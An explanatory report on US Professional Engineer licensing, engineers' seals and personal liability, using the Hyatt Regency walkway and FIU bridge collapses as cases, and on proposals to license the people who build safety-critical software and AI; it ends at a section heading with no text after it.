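# Professional Engineer licensing and personal liability as a means to safer software in the United States

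## The Professional Engineer licence and the law around it

A Professional Engineer (PE) holds a US state licence to practise engineering for the public and to seal engineering documents. The seal is a stamp and signature by which a named engineer takes personal responsibility for a design. If the work is careless, the engineer can face a state disciplinary board, and anyone the design injured can sue. Most people who write software or build AI systems have no such licence. Some engineers and legal scholars want to change that, at least for safety-critical software, whose failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property. Others think a licence first designed for irrigation works is unsuitable for software, and that the courts or rules for companies would work better.

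Licensing is the strictest of three ways a government can regulate an occupation, as described in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018). The mildest is registration, which requires people to file their names, addresses and qualifications with an agency before they begin work. Under certification, a government or private body tests people and certifies those who reach a given level of skill, but anyone else may still do the job, as with car mechanics. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work for pay without first meeting the state's standards. Programmers today can earn certificates from software vendors, but no law stops those without one from taking the same job.

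### How licensing began

Wyoming passed the first US law licensing engineers in 1907. Hur and colleagues recount that speculators without an engineer's training or experience were calling themselves engineers, and the legislature passed the law to make sure irrigation work was done properly. Golden (2019), in *Responsible Licensure*, names Charles Bellamy as the first licensee. The American Society of Civil Engineers supported the Wyoming law but otherwise resisted state control until 1910, when it published its own model law. Doctors and lawyers were already licensed by then.

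Most employers opposed strict rules and accepted licensing on condition that they could keep giving most of the work to unlicensed staff. That condition survives in the industrial exemption, a rule in state law that lets a company's own employees do engineering without a licence. Under such a rule, a car maker's employee can design the brakes for its cars without taking a licensing exam.

Nearly forty-five years passed before every state required a licence for civil engineering, and even then the requirement applied only to certain tasks. Licensing laws expanded to cover chemical, electrical, mechanical and petroleum engineers after the Second World War, and industrial engineers in the 1960s.

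### The boards and the route to a licence

There is no federal engineering licence. Each state has a board that licenses engineers, investigates complaints and disciplines offenders, and in most states the governor appoints its members. In 2025 there were 69 such boards, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026), covering the 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. The boards outnumber these 55 jurisdictions because some jurisdictions regulate engineers and surveyors separately, and Illinois has another board for structural engineers. Most of the 623 board members were engineers or surveyors, and 97 were members of the public.

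The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) is a non-profit body that the licensing boards formed in 1920 and still make up. It does not issue licences, but it writes the exams that all the boards use and publishes a model statute that state legislatures may adopt, alter or ignore. Its *Model Law* (2023) defines the practice of engineering as any service or creative work that needs engineering education, training and experience and could affect public health, safety and welfare. The definition expressly includes the design of "buildings, structures, products, machines, processes, and systems". Software is not listed, though on a broad reading "systems" covers much of it.

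The usual route to a licence has four steps:

1. A degree in engineering, normally from a programme accredited by ABET, the body that vets US engineering courses.
2. The Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam, which most candidates take around the time they graduate.
3. Four years of engineering work of increasing quality and responsibility. A master's degree can cut this to three years, and a doctorate to two.
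4. The Principles and Practice of Engineering exam, usually called the PE exam, in a particular field.

The applicant also needs five references and a good character. A computer science degree does not qualify under the *Model Law*, so many working programmers would not meet the degree requirement unless a state wrote a different rule for them. The requirement could change. In 2024 the boards voted to have a committee draft language that would let graduates in engineering technology qualify (NCEES, 2025).

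The order of the last two steps, work experience and the PE exam, is also becoming less strict. Under the 2023 *Model Law*, a candidate could sit the exam only after meeting the other requirements. A proposal in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would let candidates register for the exam directly. According to the committee, a significant number of jurisdictions already let candidates do this before completing their experience. In July 2026, Nebraska stopped requiring board approval to sit the exam, according to the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *E&A Act Updated; Effective July 17, 2026*. Experience still seems to help, as NCEES found in exam data from 2014 to 2025 that candidates with four years of work experience had the highest pass rate.

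In the year to September 2025, 57,902 people took the FE exam and 29,838 took the PE exam, excluding the separate structural engineering exam. Between 61 and 69 percent of first-time FE candidates passed, depending on the field. None of that year's PE exams was in software engineering. The closest was the computer engineering exam, which had 21 first-time and 5 repeat candidates nationwide. About 14 of them passed.

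### Responsible charge, the seal and comity

A licensed engineer may seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work, which NCEES defines as "direct control and personal supervision". The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets this strictly. Its *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

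States differ on whether "responsible charge" includes liability for the work. The California Business and Professions Code defines it as independent control and direction of the work, and the legislature added that the term "does not refer to the concept of financial liability". The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility" for the work in its definition. The practical difference is probably smaller than the wording suggests, because an injured person can also sue a careless engineer in California under ordinary negligence law.

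A seal shows the engineer's name and licence number, the state that issued the licence, and the words "professional engineer". On electronic documents, a digital signature can replace ink, and NCEES has had a model rule under which the signature becomes invalid if anyone changes any data in the file. The 2023 *Model Law* described a seal only as a symbol, an image or a list of information. One of the 2026 proposals would add that the seal means the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". An engineer who seals work that somebody else prepared without the engineer's supervision commits a disciplinary offence, even if the design is sound.

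A licence is valid only in the state that issued it. An engineer from Ohio who wants to seal a design for a site in Texas also needs a Texas licence, usually obtained through comity, in which one state grants a licence based on a licence held in another. Under the *Model Law*, the second state's board can skip the national exams and test only the applicant's knowledge of local rules. To save engineers paperwork, NCEES keeps a file of each subscriber's transcripts, exam results, work history and references, and sends it to whichever board the engineer names. It sent 63,080 files in 2024–25, according to NCEES's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

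Some states have gone further. Idaho, where most licensed engineers come from elsewhere, passed a "universal licensure" law in 2020 for all its licensed occupations. Engineers licensed in another state still have to apply for an Idaho licence, but according to the head of Idaho's engineering board in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), they can get one more easily if their existing licence is active and in good standing and its requirements were substantially equivalent.

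### How many engineers hold a licence

The boards reported 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025, up from 46,812 in 1937, the first year in NCEES's published series. An engineer licensed in six states appears six times in that total. NCEES puts the number of resident licensees, those who live in the state that licensed them, at 537,991, which is the better guide to the number of people.

Even that figure is too high. Twelve jurisdictions, including Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, do not separate residents from non-residents, and the national total counts all 174,254 of their licences as resident. Excluding them leaves 363,737, so the true number lies between that and the national total. If residents hold about 43 percent of the licences in those twelve, as they do elsewhere, the number is about 440,000.

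How common the licence is depends heavily on the field. Hur and colleagues give figures for two years:

| Field | Licensed in 1995 | Licensed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil engineers | 44% | 31% |
| Electrical engineers | 9% | 9% |
| Industrial engineers | 8% | 9% |

The 1995 figures come from an NCEES bulletin and the 2012 figures from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a federal household survey. These sources are too different to give a reliable trend, and part of the drop among civil engineers may come from the change of method. Engineers do not seem to have given up their licences in large numbers, since NCEES counted slightly more resident licences across all fields in 2012 than in 1995. The figures are also old, but they show fairly clearly that the gap between fields was large in both years. Civil engineers often design public works for outside clients, where the law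 requires a seal. Electrical engineers more often work for manufacturers, and the industrial exemption probably accounts for much of the difference.

Licensing laws cover the great majority of American engineers on paper, but most engineers in the less regulated fields never get a licence. Anyone who hopes to extend the PE licence to software faces at least the same problem as in electrical engineering. Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, conceded in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* that cybersecurity and several other new areas of practice do not always fit the frameworks behind the present licences and exams. Beckett wanted the boards to ask where the public is at risk and whether the current system deals with that risk, but did not propose licensing everything.

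### Negligence, malpractice and product liability

A board can take away a licence, but it does not compensate the victims of a bad design. Victims seek compensation in court, where the rules apply to both licensed and unlicensed people, though not always in the same way.

Negligence is a failure to take the care the law requires that harms someone who was owed that care. For example, a shopkeeper mops the floor and puts out no warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. To win a negligence claim, the customer has to prove that the shopkeeper owed customers some care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury.

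The standard of care is the level of care a court uses to judge the defendant's conduct. For most people, it is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant met it. A driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road can still fall below the standard. The jury may consider what other people usually do, but common habits do not settle the matter. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is no less negligent if every other driver in town speeds there too.

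Malpractice is negligence by a member of a recognised profession, and the profession's customs count for much more than in ordinary negligence. Courts traditionally judge the professional by customary care, meaning what accepted practitioners do, rather than by what a jury finds reasonable. If a dentist's root canal leaves a patient with a numb jaw, the patient will normally need another dentist to testify that competent dentists do the procedure differently. This can protect the professional, because jurors may not substitute their own idea of good dentistry. The test also requires customs settled enough for an expert to describe under oath, and one of the main disputes about software is whether programmers have any.

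Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. If a toaster leaves the factory with a loose wire and sets a kitchen on fire, the kitchen's owner has to prove that the toaster was defective when it left and that the defect caused the fire, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. Claims about a design, where every toaster of that model has the same weakness, are harder to win. Many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. In both kinds of case the defendant is usually a company, and the employee who designed the faulty part is seldom held personally liable.

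## How a licence makes one engineer answerable for a design

Someone hurt by a faulty product rarely learns which employee designed it. Licensing law addresses this by requiring a named engineer to seal the drawings before anyone builds from them. In 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse is one of the best-documented cases of what an engineer who seals drawings may later have to answer for.

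### From first drawing to permit

According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the hotel's owner chose an architect, who chose the engineers. G.C.E. International took on all the structural engineering. Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer on its staff, ran the project and produced the structural drawings. Jack Gillum, the firm's president and also a licensed engineer, supervised him. G.C.E. had designated Gillum as the person in charge of its engineering in Missouri, and the drawings carried his seal.

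*Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026) lists what responsible charge requires in North Carolina. The engineer must know the scope and limits of the work, have the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and keep the calculations. If a dispute arises, the engineer must show that these requirements were met. The same requirements apply when the engineer uses AI tools.

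An engineer who seals a design becomes answerable for the care that went into it, but does not guarantee that the structure will stand. States differ on how much of the design a seal covers. Under the Missouri law of the time, an engineer who sealed even one drawing became responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a signed and sealed statement disclaiming the rest. North Carolina lets two or more engineers seal the same work if each notes which part is theirs.

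The sealed drawings then go to the city or county building department, which issues the permit. State law generally reserves the design of larger buildings to licensed engineers and architects, so the department must reject drawings that lack a seal. Small houses and minor repairs are often exempt. The rule also helps the department's reviewers, who check drawings against the building code but do not have time to recalculate every beam and bolt, and so rely on somebody competent having already done it.

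The need for a seal gives the engineer some power over an employer. A design firm cannot get its permit without one, so an engineer who withholds it can stop the project, at least for a while. The firm could look for a more willing engineer, but the replacement might find the same fault and would have to take charge of the work from the start, which takes time and money. By contrast, a software company can overrule a worried programmer and release the product anyway.

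This power has limits, because a firm can sometimes find an engineer who will break the rules, and criminals can forge a seal. Evans reports a national rise in fraudulent seals, often from people on freelancing websites who use real engineers' licence numbers. Where the industrial exemption applies, a manufacturer usually needs no seal, so its engineers don't have this power.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

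The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods, three on each side, ran from the atrium roof down through both walkways. The rods supported each walkway separately, at connections to hollow steel beams. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods. One set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

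The roof would carry the same weight either way, but the load on the fourth-floor connections would differ. If two people hang from a rope and each grips it, each pair of hands supports one person. If the lower person holds the upper one's ankles instead, the upper person's hands must support both.

The walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds, or about 71,000 pounds each. If the six connections shared the weight equally, the load on each fourth-floor connection, before anyone stepped onto a walkway, was:

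- **With continuous rods:** 71,000 ÷ 6, or about 11,800 pounds.
- **With two sets of rods:** 142,000 ÷ 6, or about 23,700 pounds.

The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that investigated the collapse, found that the connections as first designed had only 60 percent of the capacity that Kansas City's building code required. As built they had 31 percent, about half as much, as expected after the load doubled. The original design therefore already fell well short of the code, and the rod change removed much of whatever margin it had.

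Duncan had several chances to catch this. He testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but his drawings did not say so, and Havens took them for finished designs. When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved it and told the architect it was sound, without doing the necessary calculations. A G.C.E. technician also asked about the change while checking the fabricator's drawings. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

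Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The cause was poor workmanship, but the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that they had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory.

On July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel was completed, the fourth-floor connections gave way while 1,500 to 2,000 people were in the lobby. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. Two licensed engineers had been responsible for the connections, and one had sealed the drawings, but neither had made sure that anyone did the calculation.

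### What the board can do

An engineer can face three separate proceedings after a failure:

| | Who brings it | What they must show | Worst result | Can insurance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board discipline | The state board, often after a complaint | A breach of the licensing law | Loss of the licence | Sometimes the legal costs |
| Civil suit | The person who suffered the loss | Negligence that caused the loss | Damages | Usually, up to a limit |
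| Criminal charge | A prosecutor | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison | Not the penalty |

A disciplinary case usually starts with a complaint, which the board's staff investigate. In Florida, a panel then decides whether there is probable cause. If there is, the engineer receives formal charges and can contest them at a hearing, negotiate a settlement or give up the licence. The board can reprimand or fine an engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence, according to DiscountPDH, a company that sells courses to engineers. The final vote takes place in public. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Accepting Disciplinary Relinquishment of License* (2026) concerns an engineer who surrendered the licence in response to the charges and did not attend the December 2025 meeting where the board considered the case.

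Missouri's board took the Hyatt case to a separate commission in February 1984. The commission heard evidence for 27 days and wrote a 442-page decision finding that Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. could all be disciplined. The board revoked all three licences. In 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations but threw out one finding against Gillum, about the false report on the atrium, because the board had never charged him with it.

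The court accepted the commission's definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". It also held that the board did not need to prove that anyone had been hurt, because the engineers could be disciplined as soon as the builders used their design with the engineers' approval, "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". A board can therefore act on a bad drawing while there is still time to fix the building, which is the clearest difference from a civil suit.

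Duncan and Gillum argued that engineers customarily let fabricators design such connections. Evidence of custom might have helped them in a malpractice suit, but the court called it irrelevant here because a custom cannot override a statute that makes the engineer responsible.

Gillum also objected that Havens's staff had drawn the faulty details after he sealed the drawings, and that he had no authority over another company's employees. The court answered that he had sealed the drawings without disclaiming anything, so he was responsible for the whole project, including Duncan's mistakes. It pointed out that Missouri exempted manufacturers' employees from licensing, so if Gillum could pass responsibility to Havens, it might fall to people the board had no power to discipline. The ruling was harsh on Gillum, but the reasoning seems sound if a seal is meant to leave no gap in responsibility.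 In a state with a similar law, an engineer who sealed software containing other companies' code could expect to be held responsible for that code too.

Most disciplinary cases are much smaller. In the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Silvio S.H. Ho* (2025), an engineer sealed deficient electrical, air-conditioning and plumbing plans for a commercial project. The board's summary mentions no accident, but the engineer agreed to give up the licence. Ezekiel Enterprises' *Florida-Laws & Rules for Professional Engineers* contains an older reprint of the state's penalties. For sealing work outside one's competence, the penalties it lists range from a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a year's probation to a $5,000 fine and revocation. The fines are small for a working engineer, so the threat to the licence matters more.

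Discipline is also uncommon. Evans counts 164 cases in North Carolina in the 2025 fiscal year, of which 29 percent, or about 48, involved Professional Engineers. The state has roughly 34,000 Professional Engineers, so that is about one case for every 700, and not every case ends in a penalty. Of the engineering cases, 47 percent came from members of the public, 21 percent from other engineers, and only 5 percent from building inspection departments, which see the drawings first.

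A state can also lose its licensing board. Alaska's was due to close on July 1, 2026, and on June 18 the governor vetoed the bill to keep it open. Legislators overrode the veto the next day, according to NCEES.

### What a licence adds in a civil suit

Under ordinary negligence law, an employee who carelessly injures someone while working is personally liable, with or without a professional licence, and so is the employer. A delivery driver who carelessly knocks down a cyclist is liable even if the company owns the van. In principle, the same goes for a programmer whose careless code injures a patient, though the patient would have to identify the programmer and prove a duty of care.

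The licence matters more when the loss is only financial. In 1993 Philippe Moransais hired an engineering company to inspect a house in Lakeland, Florida, before buying it. Two of the company's engineers did the inspection. After the purchase, Moransais found defects that he said made the house uninhabitable. He sued the company for breach of contract and the two engineers for negligence. The engineers replied that they had no contract with him and that nobody had been hurt. They relied on the economic loss rule, under which a person who has lost only money must generally sue under a contract rather than for negligence.

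The lower courts sided with the engineers, but the Supreme Court of Florida disagreed in *Moransais v. Heathman* (1999). It held that an engineer owes the client a professional duty of care even when the contract is with the engineer's employer, and that the economic loss rule does not block a malpractice claim. The court decided only that Moransais could sue, not whether the inspection had been careless. It relied partly on a Florida statute under which engineers who practise through a company remain personally liable for their own negligence. The statute also makes them liable for the negligence of anyone under their "direct supervision and control", whereas supervisors in other jobs are not usually liable for their subordinates' mistakes.

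The Florida Supreme Court later limited the economic loss rule to product liability, so the rule is no longer much of an obstacle to suing other professionals in Florida either. A licence therefore makes less difference to who can be sued there than it did in 1999.

*Moransais* created a problem for companies that became acute in a 2010 case, *Witt v. La Gorce Country Club*. The club had hired a geologist's company to work on a water-treatment system that failed. The contract capped the liability of both the company and the geologist. As the Jimerson Firm (2017), a Florida law firm, explains, the court enforced the cap for the company but not for the geologist personally, who therefore faced greater liability than the company that had taken the job.

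Florida's legislature responded in 2013. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2013) lists the conditions under which an engineer can now avoid personal liability for negligence:

- The contract is with the engineer's firm and does not name the engineer as a party.
- The contract states prominently that individual employees cannot be held liable.
- The firm keeps up any professional liability insurance that the contract requires.
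- The loss is purely economic.

Under the Florida law reproduced in Public.Law's *Design professionals; contractual limitation on liability*, a contract can limit a design professional's individual liability, except for personal injuries and damage to property that the contract does not cover. Someone in Moransais's position who signed such a contract today could sue only the company. If a ceiling the engineer had passed as safe fell on a guest, the guest could still sue the engineer. Most states let design professionals limit their individual liability by contract, according to an insurance broker's guide, RT Specialty's *Florida Law Permits Limitations of Liability Clauses for Design Professionals*. A similar law for software would let companies shield their engineers from claims over lost money, but not from claims by people the software injured.

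It is less clear whether the seal itself creates a duty in a civil suit. vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability* notes that some claimants in Missouri have cited the Hyatt ruling to argue that it does. The ruling gives them little support, since the court stressed that it was deciding a disciplinary case, not a claim for damages.

### Who actually pays

The engineer seldom pays most of a judgment personally. The employer is also liable, in Florida up to the full value of its property, and normally has more money. Many design firms buy professional liability insurance, which covers legal defence and damages for negligent work up to a limit. A firm's policy usually covers its employees for work they did on its behalf. Some employers also agree to indemnify their engineers, which means covering losses they incur in doing their jobs. California's Labor Code generally requires employers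 to do this.

Suppose a court awards $3 million against a firm and its engineer together. The firm pays the first $100,000 under its policy, and the insurer pays the next $2 million, the policy limit, which leaves $900,000. The engineer pays nothing if the firm has the money to cover the rest, but if the firm is bankrupt, the claimant can pursue the engineer's savings.

These policies usually cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so they may not pay if a building fails years after the firm that designed it has closed. They also exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Florida's 2013 law does not require firms to carry insurance unless the contract does, so a client could give up the right to sue the engineer and then find that the firm cannot pay.

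Few engineers would risk their homes for a salary, so insurance and indemnity make personal liability realistic. But this protection also weakens the financial threat that is supposed to make engineers careful. Insurers can't restore a licence that the board has revoked, so an employed engineer may well worry more about the board's penalty than about a lawsuit.

### The Florida bridge and criminal charges

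On March 15, 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a road near Miami. The collapse killed one bridge worker and five people in vehicles. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed errors by FIGG Bridge Engineers in calculating the load on one joint and its strength. The true load was almost double FIGG's figure, according to Construction Dive. A second firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design and missed the errors.

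Denney Pate, FIGG's lead designer, stamped the plans, according to the trade magazine ENR's *The Florida International University Tragedy* (2019). That made him the engineer of record, the person answerable for the design. Wide cracks appeared at the joint before the bridge collapsed. The NTSB found that the engineer of record did not recognise what they meant and did not get an independent review of the repair plan. A federal report quoted by Good Morning America concluded that he should have "immediately" had the bridge propped up and the street closed.

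Federal officials suspended FIGG and Pate from federally funded projects before the state board acted. ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment* reports that in August 2020 a judge refused to lift the suspensions while the two fought the case. In 2021 the government barred FIGG from such work until 2029, according to the Tampa Free Press. This kind of penalty does not depend on a licence, so the government could impose it on a software contractor today.

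The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' case against W. Denny Pate ended in 2022, when the board accepted the voluntary surrender of his licence and his promise not to apply for another in Florida. Its notice, *Pate, W. Denny*, contains no finding of fault. In *FIU Pedestrian Bridge*, a thread opened by samwise753 on an engineers' forum, anonymous engineers who had read the board's papers wrote that Pate had already retired and that he denied failing in his duties. They put the victims' settlement at $103 million, and several doubted that anyone had really been held accountable.

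Their doubts seem reasonable. Duncan and Gillum fought their case, and it produced hundreds of pages explaining what each engineer had failed to do. Pate's surrender took him out of practice in Florida without a long hearing, but other engineers can learn nothing from the board's notice. A surrender may also be less visible in other states. Evans's list of out-of-state penalties that an engineer must report to North Carolina's board within 30 days does not include voluntary surrender.

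A licence changes an engineer's criminal liability much less. Anyone whose extreme carelessness kills somebody can be charged with manslaughter, but the carelessness normally has to be much worse than a civil suit requires. Licensing laws add some lesser offences. In Missouri, for example, it was a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans they had neither prepared nor personally supervised.

Prosecutors are often reluctant to bring charges even after several deaths. Miami-Dade's state attorney, Katherine Fernández Rundle, called criminal charges "improbable" a day after the bridge fell. The Miami Herald noted that prosecutors there had declined to bring cases over a 2012 garage collapse that killed four workers and a 2006 concrete-pouring accident that killed three. The Herald reported that more than three years after the bridge collapse, prosecutors were still deciding whether the failure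 to close the road was a crime.

### The duty to report danger, and the risk of dismissal

Under North Carolina's rules, if someone overrules an engineer's professional judgment and this endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client, the contractor or others affected, as well as the regulatory agencies. Engineers must also report other people's breaches of the licensing law. Those who stay silent can face discipline, so a worried engineer can argue, as most employees cannot, that letting a problem go could mean losing their licence.

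The duty helps only when the engineer has recognised the danger. Duncan had assured the architect that the walkways were sound, and Pate failed to see what the cracks meant; in neither case did an employer silence an engineer.

An engineer who does object can still lose the job. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Most states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. An engineer who is fired for refusing to seal drawings that somebody else prepared without supervision has a fairly strong claim, because sealing them would be an offence. A claim is harder to make when the engineer refused because they thought a design was too risky and the employer has another expert who disagrees.

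Courts have split on whether a profession's own rules count as public policy. In a leading case, *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), an accountant said that her employer, a health insurer, had dismissed her for objecting to its accounting. The Colorado Supreme Court let her sue, holding that the state accountancy board's rules could be a source of public policy. That reasoning would extend naturally to an engineering board's rules.

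The Illinois Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Balla v. Gambro* (1991). A company fired its lawyer after he objected to the sale of kidney dialysis machines that he believed were dangerous. The court refused to let him sue for retaliatory discharge, partly because a lawyer's professional rules already required him to report the danger, so the public did not need the extra protection of a lawsuit. The decision also relied heavily on the special relationship between lawyers and clients, and a court might well treat an engineer differently. If a court did apply the same reasoning, the duty to report would weaken the engineer's case against the employer.

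Whistleblower statutes give some protection to engineers who refuse to seal a design. Florida's law for private companies protects employees who refuse to take part in violating a law, rule or regulation. It more clearly covers an engineer who refuses an employer's demand for an unlawful seal than one who objects to a lawful but risky design. Even a successful claim usually takes a long time, so an engineer who refuses needs to be able to manage without the salary in the meantime.

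## The case for licensing people who build safety-critical software and AI

Software now controls brakes, power grids and drug doses, but nobody needs a licence to write it. Supporters of licensing find this hard to justify when an engineer who designs a footbridge must pass two exams, seal the drawings and take responsibility for them. Some supporters want a licensed engineer to approve safety-critical software before its release, while others want everyone who builds commercial AI to hold a licence.

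David Parnas, a computer scientist who taught in Canada, argued in the 1990s that software engineering should be a branch of engineering with its own accredited degrees and licences. He thought people who write safety-critical programs should have to learn how to specify, document and inspect them, much as civil engineers learn to calculate loads. In the United States, Phillip Laplante, a professor at Penn State, led the committee that wrote a national PE exam in software engineering, which NCEES later dropped because hardly anyone took it. Laplante wanted to license only those whose software could endanger the public, so most programmers would not have needed a licence.

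### NSPE's position on AI

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) now argues similarly that people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee AI systems" that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of PE licensure. It says licensing ensures that they have "the necessary qualifications, experience, commitment, and accountability". It also wants the rest of the technical team to meet the same professional and ethical standards on public safety.

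In May 2019, NSPE urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to involve professional engineers in writing AI standards. The 2023 version of NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* covered people who design, develop or oversee AI, and the current version adds those who deploy it. The addition matters because a hospital that adapts a model it has bought can introduce new dangers, even if the model's maker was careful.

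What the position would require in practice is less clear. A person can meet the standards of a licence without holding one, and the statement does not specify whether unlicensed staff could work under one licensed engineer, as they do in design firms. NSPE's comments to federal agencies are more specific. The White House Office of Management and Budget had suggested that agencies use voluntary consensus standards for AI, which industry groups agree on and nobody has to follow. NSPE objected that developers could then ignore public safety, and asked for third-party verification with a professional engineer in responsible charge. Rick Guerra of NSPE wanted a "credentialed individual" with authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods.

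Third-party verification partly conflicts with NSPE's own strict view of responsible charge, which requires an engineer to take part from the start. An outside engineer could take charge of testing an AI system, but could hardly seal a design that another company had already finished. NSPE also has an interest in the outcome, since its members hold the licence that more people would need. Its statement contains no evidence that licensed engineers build safer AI.

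### Why license engineers and not companies

The most detailed proposal is *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. She would make it illegal to build commercial AI without a licence. She argues that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions, so the law should regulate the people who make those decisions.

One of Sharma's examples is the AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 and predict its course. Some teams built, tested and deployed theirs within four weeks. A review of 62 models for reading chest scans found none fit for clinical use, and other researchers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested their tools. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell such products to hospitals if they could have lost their licences for it. That seems plausible for the tools on sale, but academics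 built many of the models reviewed, and the licence she proposes would not cover research.

Other decisions need more than technical skill. Courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher risk score. Researchers showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no program can treat them equally in both respects. Someone has to decide which kind of equal treatment to favor, and at present that person is often an engineer with no training in such questions.

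Sharma doesn't expect companies to fix this, because careful companies fall behind careless competitors. Google built a tool that could identify strangers from photographs but didn't release it because it considered the tool too dangerous. Clearview AI and PimEyes released similar tools anyway, and Clearview's founder had built his from free code and published research. A licensing law would bind the engineers at all three companies.

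She also thinks government agencies are too slow and too easily lobbied to write good technical rules on their own, and that people who sue technology companies rarely succeed. In her view, licensing companies rather than engineers would favour the largest companies, which can best afford to comply, whereas an engineer could take a personal licence to a start-up.

One objection to licensing engineers is that executives decide what to build and when to release it. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, replied that executives lack the expertise to know whether their plans are feasible or wise. A hospital's managers set its budget, but they can't cut it so far that doctors would have to commit malpractice. Hospitals depend on surgeons because nobody else may legally operate, so the comparison holds only if the law also forbids companies to build safety-critical software and AI without licensed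 people.

In return, courts would judge engineers by customary care, so a jury could not treat every bad result as proof of carelessness, and employers would probably pay for their insurance. The profession could also require members to share safety information across companies. The American Medical Association, for example, condemns doctors who keep new techniques from colleagues for personal gain. Bryan Choi, another law professor, would let courts apply the malpractice standard to software developers without any licence, but is sceptical of applying it to AI engineers, whose field is new and lacks agreed standards. Sharma sees that as a reason to create a profession, and doubts that a change in the courts alone would do much to change how people build AI.

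### From a degree to a disciplinary hearing

Sharma's plan would first make courses in safety, security and ethics compulsory for AI degrees. These degrees already have many courses in common, but very few require any in those subjects.

Graduates would then need a licence. In 2023 she left open whether Congress or the states should create it. By 2025 she preferred a single federal board, because AI products cross state lines, and pointed to the federal licences for pilots and nuclear reactor operators. The board would first define AI engineering. Training a model would count and configuring one probably would, but she leaves the board to decide whether compiling data and testing do. She would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities on the ground that they don't build products for the public. This exemption leaves a large gap because, as she also warns, people can strip the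 safeguards from openly released models.

Next, the profession would write binding technical and ethical standards. Sharma calls the existing ones from NIST and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, "threadbare". Her model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, field-testing drafts and inviting public comment. AI standards could start with a few clear prohibitions, but six years between versions would be far too slow for a field that she says moves faster than regulators.

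Finally, engineers would discipline other engineers. Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board, which could order retraining, impose a fine or probation, restrict the engineer's work, or revoke the licence. She cites the Hyatt Regency case in proposing that the person who gives final approval answer for the whole product, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

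### Her answers on monopoly and capture

Licensed professions have often used their boards to keep competitors out. Sharma admits that licences for hair braiders are hard to defend, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that critics generalise from the worst cases. Even they, she says, accept licensing where customers cannot judge the work for themselves, and few people can judge an AI system.

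Her safeguards come from medicine's mistakes:

- **Outdated standards.** Doctors let state legislatures write standards of care into statutes, which went out of date. Congress should leave the standards to the profession.
- **Weak enforcement.** Medical boards lacked the staff and money to discipline bad doctors. The AI board should have a proper budget and open proceedings, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards.
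- **Barriers to entry.** Doctors held most of the seats on their boards and limited competition. Half of the AI board's members should not be practising AI engineers.

Sharma also relies on antitrust law as a safeguard. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a state licensing board can face antitrust claims unless the state has clearly authorised its conduct and actively supervises it. But federal agencies are generally immune from antitrust suits, so antitrust law would be a weaker check on a federal board. The other safeguards depend on Congress to fund the board well, choose good members and resist lobbying. It is odd to expect this of a government that she considers too slow, too uninformed and too close to industry to regulate AI directly.

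### A voluntary version

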